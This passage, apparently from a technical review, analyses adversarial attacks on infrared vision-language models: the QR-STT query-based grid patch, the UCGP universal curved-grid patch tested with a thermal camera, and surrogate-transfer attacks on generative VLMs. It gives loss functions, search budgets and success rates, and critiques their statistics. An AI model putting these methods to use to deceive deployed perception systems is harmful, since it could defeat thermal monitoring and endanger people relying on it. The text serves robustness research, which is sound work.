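$R$ draws the cells with the intensity, blur and roundness given in $h$. $\mathcal W$ places the drawing using the position, size and rotation in $g$, and clip keeps every pixel in the valid range. Hot cells brighten the image, cold cells darken it and neutral cells leave it unchanged. The scene remains visible through the pattern because the program adds the pattern to the image instead of pasting it on top.

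"Hot" and "cold" refer only to pixel brightness. Chen and colleagues worked with stored images and didn't test whether a warm or cool object in front of a thermal camera could produce the pattern.

A standard QR code of this size has 208 data cells. If QR-STT follows the standard layout, three states per cell allow $3^{208}$ patterns, or about $10^{99}$, for each position and size. By comparison, the light triangle of Zhao and colleagues had nine parameters. A large space of patterns gives the attacker more chances of finding one that leads to a particular label, but it is also much harder to search.

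Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *InfraQR*, also used a grid of the same size with three fixed corner markers. However, they set the cells using gradients from a surrogate model and counted any wrong label as a success, so their attack has little in common with QR-STT apart from its appearance.

### The loss

QR-STT looks for the pattern with the lowest total loss, which has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=L_{\text{sem}}+a\,L_{\text{top}}+b\,L_{\text{vis}} ,$$

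where the weights $a$ and $b$ set how much the layout of the cells and the visible distortion count. The first part, the semantic term, is about the label. Let $t$ be the target label, $s$ the original (source) label and $S_c$ the cosine for label $c$. Then

$$L_{\text{sem}}=\Big[\max_{c\neq t,s}S_c-S_t+m\Big]_+ +\beta\,\big[S_s-S_t+m_s\big]_+ ,$$

where $[u]_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. The first bracket reaches zero once the target leads every label other than the source by at least $m$. The second reaches zero once the target leads the source by at least $m_s$, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters.

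In the infrared person example, the target is "dog", and the illustrative settings are 0.01 for both margins and 1 for $\beta$. The clean image has cosine similarities of 0.27 with "person", 0.24 with "dog" and 0.21 with "car". The altered image has similarities of 0.255 with "person", 0.262 with "dog" and 0.21 with "car".

| Part of the semantic term | Clean image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
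| "car" minus "dog" plus 0.01 | −0.02, counts as 0 | −0.042, counts as 0 |
| "person" minus "dog" plus 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The label flips from "person" to "dog" when their scores are equal, which corresponds to a loss of 0.01. At a loss of 0.003, the attack has already succeeded, but "dog" leads by only 0.007, so the search can still reduce the loss by widening the lead to 0.01. With CLIP's scale of 100, that would make "dog" about 2.7 times as probable as "person", up from about twice as probable. A larger lead gives some protection against small changes that might flip the label back.

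With "car" as the target, the loss on the same images rises from 0.11 for the clean image to 0.117 for the altered one. The alteration fully succeeds for an attacker who accepts any wrong label, but it moves an attacker who wants "car" slightly further from the goal.

The second part of the loss controls the layout of the cells:

$$L_{\text{top}}=\Big|\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal E}|M_{uv}|-\rho_0\Big|+\eta\,L_{\text{tv}} .$$

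$\mathcal E$ is the set of editable cells. The fraction is the share of these cells that are hot or cold, and the loss grows as this share moves away from a preferred value $\rho_0$. $L_{\text{tv}}$ is the sum of the differences between neighbouring cells, divided by the number of editable cells. A hot cell next to a neutral one adds 1 to the sum and a hot cell next to a cold one adds 2, so the search favours connected patches over a checkerboard. The weight $\eta$ sets how much $L_{\text{tv}}$ counts.

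The third part limits visible distortion:

$$L_{\text{vis}}=\big[D-\delta_{\max}\big]_+ +\mu\,\big[\gamma_{\min}-\mathrm{SSIM}\big]_+ .$$

$D$ is the average change in brightness per pixel. SSIM (structural similarity) is a standard measure of how alike two images are, and it equals 1 when they are identical. The weight $\mu$ balances the two brackets, each of which adds nothing while the image stays within that bracket's limit.

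These limits are weaker than they look. $D$ averages over the whole image, so a small pattern can be quite visible and still score low. If a pattern covered a tenth of the image and half its cells changed the brightness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, $D$ would be only 0.01. The limits are also applied as penalties, so the search can break them if the semantic score improves enough. An attack counts as a success whenever the target ranks first, even if the image breaks the limits, so the success rate should be read together with the SSIM results.

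### The search

A few thousand queries are too few to search all cells, positions and drawing settings at once, so QR-STT works from coarse to fine, starting each stage from the best result of the previous one. Moon and colleagues had used a similar idea for whole-image noise. Their search first decides whether to brighten or darken large blocks of pixels, then splits each block into four and revises the choices.

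| Stage | What the search sets | Population | Generations | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse zones | Position, size, rotation and intensity, plus one shared value for all cells in a zone | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Single cells | A separate value for each editable cell | 50 | 16 | 800 |
| Rendering | Intensity, blur, roundness and small corrections to the placement | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |

The first four columns describe the default "fast" setting. The last column is a calculation that assumes the attack scores its whole population once per generation. It totals about 2,480 candidates for each image and target, or about 7,440 for an image attacked with all three targets.

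The population searches described earlier work with continuous numbers, but a cell has only three states, so QR-STT gives each cell a hidden continuous value and two thresholds that determine its state. If the thresholds were −0.3 and 0.3, a value of 0.1 would make the cell neutral and a value of 0.4 would make it hot. Moving the value from 0.1 to 0.2 would not change the image, so many small search steps have no effect on the loss.

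A final round of greedy flips avoids this problem by changing the cell states directly. It switches a few cells at a time between cold, neutral and hot, and keeps a change only if the total loss falls. It stops when no change lowers the loss or the query budget runs out. The flips require queries beyond the 2,480.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts practical query limits at a few hundred to a few thousand. QR-STT would need a number near the upper end of that range for a single image and label. The scene would also have to stay the same during the search, because QR-STT searches for a new pattern for each image.

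The rendering stage gets almost half of the candidate budget, although it has only a handful of settings. The stage that sets the individual cells gets 800 candidates, or about four per cell if there are 208 cells.

### Success rates

Chen and colleagues tested QR-STT on four encoders adapted to infrared, using ten infrared images from each of 30 classes. They kept only images that the encoder labelled correctly before the attack, and ran a separate search for each of the target labels "bicycle", "car" and "dog".

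Chen and colleagues compared QR-STT with three patterns from earlier studies that aimed to hide people from infrared detectors. AdvGrid uses a grid, HCB uses hot and cold blocks, and AdvICRS uses smooth curves. They adapted all three to seek a chosen label, with the same targets and query limits. The table gives targeted success rates in percent. The means for each encoder, and for each target in the bottom row, are calculated from the published rates.

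| Encoder | QR-STT, bicycle | QR-STT, car | QR-STT, dog | QR-STT, mean | AdvGrid, mean | HCB, mean | AdvICRS, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 42.85 | 24.79 | 38.50 | 35.38 | 11.16 | 8.49 | 6.05 |
| Meta-CLIP | 35.91 | 31.40 | 30.27 | 32.53 | 15.34 | 8.15 | 6.10 |
| EVA-CLIP | 28.40 | 35.20 | 34.80 | 32.80 | 14.43 | 7.24 | 3.33 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 33.94 | 42.95 | 32.34 | 36.41 | 14.53 | 10.45 | 4.27 |
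| All four | 35.28 | 33.59 | 33.98 | 34.28 | 13.87 | 8.58 | 4.94 |

QR-STT had the highest rate for all 12 combinations of encoder and target, and its mean rate was about 2.5 times AdvGrid's. The same images also changed the captions and answers of six generative VLMs that were not used in the search.

An attack that gave every image a random wrong label from a list of 30 would produce the chosen label once in 29 attempts, or 3.4% of the time. AdvICRS did little better than this. QR-STT's rate was ten times as high, so it must have steered many images towards the chosen label.

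The rates for individual targets support this. HCB reached "dog" on 12.5% of images and "bicycle" on 6.5%, and AdvGrid reached them on 17.9% and 10.2%. The HCB and AdvGrid patterns may push images somewhat towards "dog" whichever label the attacker seeks. By contrast, QR-STT's means for the three targets lie within two points of each other, and "car" was the hardest target on OpenCLIP but the easiest on OpenAI CLIP.

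Chen and colleagues call EVA-CLIP the more robust encoder, and their results give this some support. EVA-CLIP has the lowest average over all four patterns (14.5%, compared with 15.3% to 16.4% for the others) and the lowest rates against HCB and AdvICRS. Against QR-STT, however, Meta-CLIP has a slightly lower mean than EVA-CLIP (32.53% compared with 32.80%). The differences are too small to rank the encoders with confidence.

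### Which parts of the attack matter

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Success fell most without the search over individual cells. Similarity to the original image fell most without the soft rendering, which keeps the contrast low, blurs the pattern and rounds the cells.

The result for individual cells suggests that much of the attack's strength comes from setting many small areas separately. Any fine grid allows this, so the result is little evidence that the QR layout itself helps. A fairer test would compare the layout with a plain grid that has the same number of editable cells, contrast and query budget.

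Other tests varied one setting at a time. Larger patterns and stronger brightness changes raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. Activating a moderate share of cells worked better than activating very few. Increasing the query budget helped a great deal when it was small, but much less when it was already large.

A larger budget would therefore probably not raise the rate far above 34% without other changes. The distortion limits may rule out stronger patterns, or the search may settle on a mediocre pattern and spend its remaining queries refining it. Giving more of the 2,480 candidates to the single-cell stage would be an easy way to check the second explanation.

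### Missing counts and intervals

Chen and colleagues don't report how many images passed the initial check, and the number could vary widely. *InfraPatch* gives the counts and 95% intervals for each model, and its adapted OpenAI CLIP got 165 of 300 clean images right. Li and colleagues report 98.67% clean accuracy for OpenAI CLIP on their own 300 infrared images, or 296 correct.

The table shows what a success rate of about 34% would mean in each case. The intervals are calculated with the Wilson method, which *InfraPatch* also uses.

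| Images that passed the check | Successful attacks | 95% interval | Share of all 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 56 | 27% to 41% | 19% |
| 296 | 101 | 29% to 40% | 34% |

Each interval is wide enough to cover the differences between the encoders' means. Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP differ by one or two successful attacks out of several hundred.

Eight of the nine published OpenAI CLIP rates for AdvGrid, HCB and AdvICRS correspond to whole numbers of images out of 250. None of QR-STT's three rates does, and no total up to 300 images gives whole numbers for all three. The researchers may have scored the methods on different sets of images, or QR-STT's rates may be averages over several runs.

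This is unlikely to change the overall ranking. With 250 images per method, a gap of up to about 8 points could easily arise by chance, but QR-STT leads the next-best pattern by more than 10 points in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception is "dog" on OpenAI CLIP, where it leads AdvGrid by 6.7 points.

### If the attacker sees only the final label

QR-STT needs a score for every class. If it received only the top label, its search would have no guidance until that label happened to be "dog".

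Ilyas and colleagues measured how much each loss of information costs in targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the two harder settings, the attack starts from a picture of the target class, which already has the target as its top label. It then restores the original image step by step while keeping the target label on top. When only the label is visible, the attack adds random noise to an image many times and uses how often the target label remains in place of the missing score.

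Newer methods need fewer queries but still fail often. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) allowed each attack up to 5,000 queries and let it see only the model's top label. On ImageNet, their method reached the chosen label for 40.2% of images, while five other methods ranged from 0% to 35.5%. With 500 queries, their rate was 17.1%. With 5,000 queries, giving the attacker 30 example pictures of the target class instead of one raised the rate from 40.2% to 77.4%.

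These rates are not comparable with QR-STT's, even though some of the numbers are similar. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and the attacks could change every pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness range.

Yuan and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find a starting point. They took the difference between the original image and another picture, kept only whether each pixel value went up or down, and changed the original image in that direction by increasing amounts. When the other picture came from a random wrong class, the method reached the chosen label in 21% of trials with 10 labels, 3.6% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. When it came from the target class, the rates were 39%, 12% and 10%. With 30 labels, as in the infrared test, the rate would probably fall between those for 10 and 100 labels.

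CLIP-style models can be vulnerable to attackers who see only labels, at least when any wrong label will do. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a large CLIP model on 200 photographs of everyday objects. Their untargeted method changed the whole image and succeeded on 50% of the photographs within 100 queries and on 78.5% within 1,000.

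QR-STT could not directly copy the method of Ilyas and colleagues, which starts from a picture of the target class, such as a dog. That works if the attacker may change every pixel, but QR-STT may only add a small, faint grid to the picture of a person. An attacker could try to find a high-contrast grid that already produces the label "dog" and then lower its contrast as long as the label stays the same. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether such a grid exists for most images and how many queries it would take to find one.

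## Tests of one reusable patch, on stored images and with a thermal camera

A universal patch lets an attacker search once and reuse the same pattern, whereas QR-STT has to search again for every new image. In a study from April 2026, revised that July, Hu, Dong and colleagues presented the Universal Curved-Grid Patch (UCGP), which they describe as the first universal patch for infrared VLMs. They tested it on stored images and with a thermal camera.

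### Earlier attacks that hide a person

Much of UCGP's design comes from attacks on infrared person detectors. A detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. It reports the person only if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, so the attacker tries to lower the score below the threshold.

The studies differ mainly in what the search could change. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) arranged several simple blocks. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (Hu and Shi, 2023) used two curves, and *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) used a grid. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) used the detector's weights and gradients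 to find a patch's outline. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched for a single pattern to reuse on every person. The table gives each attack's success rate on the main detector in its study.

| Attack | What the search sets | Search method | Stored images | Camera test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOTCOLD Block (HCB) | Shape and position of blocks | Particle swarm | 40.4% | Over 90% close up, about 34% farther away |
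| Infrared blocks (AdvIB) | Position, length and angle of blocks | Differential evolution | 49.2% | 40.8% to 100%, depending on distance and angle |
| Learnable-shape patch | Outline and position | Gradients | 93.6% | 76.7% to 94.7%, depending on conditions |
| Infrared curves (AdvIC) | Shape of two curves | Particle swarm | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Infrared grid (AdvGrid) | Which cells to fill | Genetic algorithm | 80.0% | 91.9% |
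| Reusable patch (UPPA) | Curved cells, the same for all images | Particle swarm | 62.4% | 92.6% |

The studies used different detectors, images and cameras, so these rates cannot be used to rank the attacks. UPPA and AdvGrid both did better in front of a camera than on stored images, probably because the researchers filmed people at chosen distances, while the stored images show a wider range of street scenes. Chengyin Hu is an author of four of the six studies and of UCGP, so the studies are not independent of one another.

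Researchers disagree about which of these patterns are universal. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023) classes HOTCOLD Block as universal, whereas Hu, Guo and colleagues say it needs a new search for each person. The algorithm Wei, Wang and colleagues published for HOTCOLD Block runs through the whole dataset and returns one result, which supports classing it as universal.

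The benefit of optimising a patch varied widely between studies. In the learnable-shape study, a patch never succeeded when neither its shape nor its position was optimised. AdvIB had a success rate of 49.2%, compared with 44.6% for randomly placed blocks of the same number and size. HOTCOLD Block reached 40.4%, compared with 23.9% for random blocks that did not overlap. With the most and largest blocks in the test, the gap narrowed to 89.9% against 88.4%, so a pattern that covers enough of a person can hide them without any optimisation.

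Hiding a person from a detector is also a different task from changing a description. A detector can report nothing, so the attacker only has to lower its score for the person far enough. A CLIP-style classifier always picks the label with the highest score, so the attacker has to make another label overtake "person". In the example of the infrared person, an attack could lower the cosine for "person" from 0.27 to 0.25 without changing the chosen label, because "dog" is still at 0.24. A patch that works well against detectors may therefore do little to a VLM.

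The type of network also matters. On DETR, a transformer-based detector, HOTCOLD Block succeeded on only 4.5% of people, AdvGrid on 6.1%, UPPA on 20.2% and AdvIB on 32.1%. Several researchers suggest that transformers resist local patterns better. The CLIP encoders in the UCGP tests are also transformers, but one of them was very easy to fool.

### What UCGP optimises

UCGP's pattern is a grid. The search can switch each cell on or off and bend its edges, within limits that stop the edges from crossing. If $\theta$ stands for all these settings, a program $R$ draws the pattern on the person in image $x_i$, in the region $b_i$:

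$$x_i'=R(x_i,\theta,b_i) .$$

The position and scale change with the person, but $\theta$ stays the same for all images.

The loss contains no label. It describes how the encoder normally represents people and rewards patches that break this pattern. Let $z_i$ be the encoder's vector for a clean image of a person and $\mu$ the average of these vectors. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the vectors differ most from one another. These directions form the columns of a matrix $U_k$ and span a subspace that covers most of the ordinary variation between images of people. For the vector $z_i'$ of a patched image, UCGP measures the squared distance from that subspace:

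$$r_i=\big\|(I-U_kU_k^{\top})(z_i'-\mu)\big\|^2 .$$

Suppose a vector had only three numbers and clean images of people varied only in the first. If a patched image differed from the average by 0.3 in the first number and 0.2 in the second, $r_i$ would be $0.2^2=0.04$. The 0.3 does not count because clean images already vary in the first number. The subspace term of the loss is the negative of the average $r_i$, so the search makes the distance as large as it can.

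A patch could increase this distance by moving all the vectors together, which would leave people grouped in one place. The neighbourhood term therefore compares which images lie close together before and after the attack:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{nbr}}=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\big(\ln Q_{ij}-\ln P_{ij}\big) .$$

$P_{ij}$ is the weight of image $j$ among the neighbours of image $i$ when the images are clean, and $Q_{ij}$ is the same weight after patching. If an image has two neighbours with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the patch changes both weights to 0.5, that image adds $-(0.9\ln1.8+0.1\ln0.2)\approx-0.37$ to the loss. It would add zero if the weights did not change. More disruption therefore lowers the loss, which the search minimizes. A third term penalizes large patches, sharp edges and strong contrast with the surroundings.

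Moving an image out of the "person" subspace doesn't necessarily change its label. With 80 labels, the ranking depends on at most 79 directions, while a CLIP image vector has several hundred dimensions. A patch could move the vectors far in the other directions and leave "person" as the top label. The success rate therefore shows whether a loss that doesn't use labels causes wrong labels in practice.

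To prepare the patch for a camera, Hu, Dong and colleagues average the loss over random changes to the image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{EOT}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[\mathcal L(f(t(x')))\big] ,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $t$ is a random combination of changes in scale, position, angle, blur, noise, compression and brightness. A separate step warps the patch smoothly, as if it lay on a surface that bends. A patch with a good average has to survive many versions of the same picture.

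### The search, and why the image vector must be visible

The search method is MetaDE, which runs one differential evolution inside another. The inner search optimizes the patch, and the outer one tunes the inner search's settings, such as the factor $F$ that scales its steps. On three of the first five test functions in *MetaDE* (2025), it tied with ordinary differential evolution. On the other two it reached much lower values, 0.013 against 44.9 and 2.02 against 83.3.

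UCGP keeps 50 candidates for 100 generations, so it tries about 5,000 patches, each on a sample of the images. If an attacker scored each patch on 30 images, the search would take about 150,000 queries. QR-STT would use as many queries on about 60 images. UCGP makes all its queries before the attack, and the finished patch needs no more.

Hu, Dong and colleagues need the "representation-visible" setting because their search calculates both $r_i$ and the neighbour weights from the image vector. If a service returned only a caption, the search would have no quantity to minimise. Scores for all 80 labels would not be enough either, because they contain no information about most of the vector's dimensions. The attacker also needs a set of clean images of people to estimate $\mu$ and $U_k$.

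The researchers say this access suits an audit, where a developer might let a tester see the encoder's output, and they list it as a limitation of their evidence. UCGP's results therefore do not show what an attacker could achieve through a normal captioning service.

### Success on stored images

The main test used infrared-style versions of COCO photographs. Hu, Dong and colleagues sampled 300 images that the model had labeled "person" with a probability above 50%. An attack succeeded if the model chose any of the other 79 labels. For comparison, they adapted three patterns from attacks on detectors to the same task and loss. The intervals in the table use the Wilson method.

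| Encoder | QR-Code | HCB | AdvGrid | UCGP | UCGP successes out of 300 | 95% interval for UCGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 22.67% | 20.33% | 19.33% | 94.33% | 283 | 91% to 96% |
| OpenCLIP | 20.33% | 34.00% | 25.00% | 61.67% | 185 | 56% to 67% |
| EVA-CLIP | 17.67% | 20.00% | 27.67% | 48.00% | 144 | 42% to 54% |
| Meta-CLIP | 19.00% | 20.67% | 19.67% | 34.33% | 103 | 29% to 40% |

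UCGP beat the best of the other patterns on every encoder, by 14 to 72 percentage points. This was not because it looked stranger. GPT-5 rated the naturalness of the images on a five-point scale and gave UCGP 2.25 to 2.37, the other patterns 2.04 to 2.26, and clean images 3.26. (The identity of one comparison pattern is unclear, because Hu, Dong and colleagues call it HCB but cite the AdvIB study for it.)

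UCGP's best result is 94.33%, and its mean over the four encoders is 59.6%. The gap is possibly due to the researchers' use of OpenAI CLIP for most of their later experiments, including those on the patch's settings, since they may have found settings that suit this encoder especially well. Tuning the settings separately for each encoder would show how much of the difference comes from the encoders.

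The intervals are valid only if the 300 images were not used in the search for the patch, but the main text describes no separate test set. Hu, Dong and colleagues chose 300 images because the success rate stopped rising once the search used that many, which suggests that they measured success on the same images they used in the search. If so, part of a patch's success could come from peculiarities of those images.

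A further experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers applied each encoder's patch from the COCO images, unchanged, to four collections of images from real thermal cameras. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Encoder | COCO, infrared-style | LSOTB-TIR | LLVIP | M3FD | FLIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33 | 98.53 | 93.36 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| OpenCLIP | 61.67 | 23.64 | 26.40 | 21.91 | 14.81 |
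| EVA-CLIP | 48.33 | 46.84 | 51.42 | 16.77 | 11.76 |
| Meta-CLIP | 34.33 | 46.58 | 46.09 | 32.60 | 12.12 |

On OpenAI CLIP, the patch did not depend on the particular COCO images. Patches optimised on any one of the five collections succeeded on at least 81% of the images in each of the others. On OpenCLIP, however, the rate fell by more than half on every new collection. The FLIR results probably come from few images, since the three low rates match 4 successes out of 27, 2 out of 17 and 4 out of 33.

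The patches were usually much less effective on new encoders than on new images. The same patch also lowered the quality of captions and answers.

### Other kinds of object

Hu, Dong and colleagues repeated the search for three other categories, with a new patch and a new set of clean vectors for each. On 300 images per category, the patches succeeded on 98.67% for dogs, 61.00% for cars and 56.00% for bicycles. The method therefore doesn't depend on the shape of a person. They suggest that the rates for cars and bicycles are lower because the patch covers less of the detail that identifies them, but they did not vary the coverage for each category to test this.

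They also report how much the score of the winning wrong label rose, but these numbers are hard to interpret. For the person patch on OpenAI CLIP, the rise is 30.80 in one comparison and 98.75 in another, although the success rate is 94.33% in both. If the scores are cosines multiplied by 100, a rise of 98.75 means a cosine increased by almost 1, whereas competing labels normally differ by a few hundredths. This problem does not affect the success rates, which depend only on which label ranks first.

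### Curves, search method and loss

To find out what makes UCGP work, the researchers replaced one part at a time and kept the query budget the same. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Version | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UCGP | 94.33 | 61.67 | 34.33 | 48.00 |
| Ordinary differential evolution instead of MetaDE | 76.00 | 54.67 | 30.33 | 46.33 |
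| Free choice of every pixel in the patch | 30.33 | 21.67 | 13.33 | 12.33 |
| Straight edges | 7.00 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Random connections in the grid | 5.33 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The low rates for straight edges and random connections show that covering part of the image with a grid-like pattern doesn't always stop OpenAI CLIP from recognising the person. The version with random connections is also the closest thing in the study to an unoptimised patch, although it is unclear how much of it the search could still adjust.

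A patch with free pixels can copy nearly any curved grid, so the best pixel patch should be at least about as strong as the best UCGP patch. The pixel patch's lower rate therefore means that the search didn't find a strong one, which is unsurprising because it had thousands of pixel values to set and tried only about 5,000 candidates. The curved grid helps by limiting the search to a small set of patterns that happens to contain effective ones.

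Using straight edges instead of curves weakened UCGP by 31 to 87 points, which is surprising because the same change weakened CFGPatch, the fractal patch for paired cameras, by only 6 to 17. UCGP with straight edges also did worse than AdvGrid, which has straight-edged cells too. The two grids differ in other ways, so this is not a contradiction, but it leaves open whether the curves themselves matter or the search works badly on the straight version.

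MetaDE added 18.3 points on OpenAI CLIP, 7 on OpenCLIP, 4 on Meta-CLIP and 1.7 on EVA-CLIP, where the gain is five images out of 300. Hu, Dong and colleagues do not report repeated searches from different random starts, so the two smallest gains could be due to chance.

Both main terms of the loss contributed. Without the neighbourhood term, the success rate on OpenAI CLIP fell from 94.33% to 68.33%, and without the subspace term it fell to 35.00%. Removing the subspace term also caused the larger drop on the other three encoders. This term pushes image vectors away from the usual range for people, which therefore seems to account for most of the attack's success.

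### The camera test

For the camera test, Hu, Dong and colleagues used one infrared camera to film people with the patch in indoor and outdoor scenes. They recorded 80 to 90 seconds per scene and sampled three frames per second. The average untargeted success rate was 70.76% indoors and 73.96% outdoors, and it fell at the longest distances.

The patch clearly keeps some of its effect when a camera records it. But the drop from 94.33% on stored images does not isolate the camera's effect, because the people, backgrounds and viewing angles also changed.

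Three frames per second for 80 to 90 seconds give 240 to 270 frames per scene, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the model misreads one, it will probably misread the next. A standard correction for such groups is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ the number in each group of similar frames and $\rho$ the correlation within a group. Suppose 250 frames form groups of 30, or ten seconds each, with a correlation of 0.5. They then carry as much information as about 16 independent frames. For a success rate of 72%, the 95% interval would widen from between 66% and 77% to between 48% and 88%.

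The grouping and the correlation are assumptions, but the three-point difference between indoors and outdoors is too small to mean much under any realistic choice of either. Hu, Dong and colleagues suggest that the busier outdoor background made it easier to draw the model away from "person". The outdoor videos also covered longer distances (7.8 to 12.6 metres, compared with 6.2 to 11.0 indoors), so comparing the two rates does not isolate the effect of the background. The detector studies also relied on frames from few videos. Wei, Yu and Huang took about 200 frames from a single 20-second video for each condition, and Wei, Wang and colleagues took 112 from eight videos.

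A bigger gap is that the main text reports no success rate for the same people without the patch. The model learned from synthetic infrared images and may misread some real ones even without an attack. If it misread 20% of clean frames, the patch would have caused the error in at least 51% of indoor frames, and if it misread 40%, in at least 31%. Such error rates are possible, since adapted classifiers in *InfraPatch* got 40% to 56% of clean infrared-style images wrong, though on a different set of labels. The main text also reports no camera test of a plain patch of the same size, so it is unclear how much the pattern contributes.

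Hu, Dong and colleagues used the same camera model as the UPPA study. Thermal cameras differ in resolution and how they turn temperature into brightness, and many adjust contrast automatically, so a pattern may look different on another camera model. Tiliwalidi and colleagues report that AdvGrid worked on several camera models, but they tested it against detectors rather than vision-language models. Hu, Dong and colleagues say the changes they simulated for UCGP do not fully cover shifts in air temperature, differences in sensor response, objects that partly block the view, or processing inside the camera. They call for future tests with longer videos and several cameras.

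## Experiments with substitute models on visible-light images

QR-STT needs the victim model's score for every class, and UCGP needs that model's image vectors. An attacker who has neither can optimise an image on surrogate models, usually open CLIP encoders, and then try it on the victim. Researchers developed this approach on ordinary photographs, and InfraQR applies it to infrared images.

### What the attacker optimises

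Let $f$ be the surrogate's image network and $v$ a target vector of length 1. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ J(\delta)=\langle\operatorname{norm}(f(x+\delta)),\,v\rangle\quad\text{with every value of }\delta\text{ between }-\epsilon\text{ and }\epsilon .$$

The target $v$ can be the text vector of "A photo of a dog" or the image vector of a picture of a dog. An untargeted attack instead lowers the cosine between the altered image and the clean one. The pixel limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change faint. With a limit of 8, no colour value moves by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or about 3%. The studies below use limits from 2 to 16.

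Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, projected gradient descent can solve this step by step:

$$\delta'=\operatorname{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta J),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big) .$$

Each step moves every colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the cosine, then cuts back any value that exceeds the limit.

Images optimised on one surrogate easily overfit its peculiarities and then fail on other models, as *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. One remedy is to average the objective $J$ over an ensemble of surrogates, so that a change has to work on all of them. Another is to crop, resize or shift the image at random before each step, so that the attack cannot rely on exact pixel alignment. A universal perturbation is one noise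 pattern added to every image, so it has to rely on patterns that affect the encoder in general rather than on the details of a single photograph.

### Matching features, then querying the victim

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) laid the foundation for these attacks on generative VLMs in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They gave each ImageNet photograph a random COCO caption as its target and changed each pixel value by at most 8. Their surrogates were CLIP and BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. One version of the attack matched the photograph's vector to the caption's text vector. The other used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from the caption, then matched the photograph's vector to that picture's vector.

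On one CLIP surrogate, text matching raised the average cosine similarity with the target caption from 0.142 to 0.570. The generated pictures, which show the target scene, scored only 0.313, so the much higher score from text matching is a sign of overfitting. Image matching reached 0.302, close to the score of the generated pictures.

The researchers then showed the images to six VLMs, asked what each image contained, and measured the cosine similarity between the answer and the target caption. The table gives this similarity, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

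| Victim | Clean image | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching plus queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Image matching transferred better to every victim, although text matching had scored almost twice as high on the surrogate. A high score on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to transfer. (The text-matching results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for all five text encoders, so one set is probably a copying error.)

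Answers about the clean images already have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with an unrelated caption, so an attack's effect in this table is the increase over that baseline. Image matching added only 0.012 on LLaVA and 0.015 on Img2Prompt.

The last column adds a second stage, in which the attacker queries the victim. The attacker estimates a gradient from random noise, much as Ilyas and colleagues did, but uses it to raise the cosine similarity between the victim's answer and the target caption. This requires only the victim's text output. A sentence gives more feedback than a single label because it can move towards the target a few words at a time. Zhao, Pang and colleagues used 100 queries per estimate and eight update steps, or about 800 queries per image if each step used a new estimate.

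On Img2Prompt and LLaVA, nearly all of the improvement came after the queries began, so the final results are little evidence of how well transfer works alone. On UniDiffuser, the researchers also split the limit on pixel changes between the transfer and query stages, which worked better than using either stage alone.

### Similar text and the target text

Similarity can rise because the model described the target or merely because it stopped describing the original. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *Chain of Attack* and added GPT-4 as a judge to compare each generated text with the original and target descriptions. GPT-4 gave 1 point for a match with the target, 0.5 for a text unrelated to both, and 0 for a text that still fitted the original.

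Their attack represents an image by its own vector combined with that of a caption $c$:

$$F=\alpha f_I(x)+(1-\alpha)f_T(c) .$$

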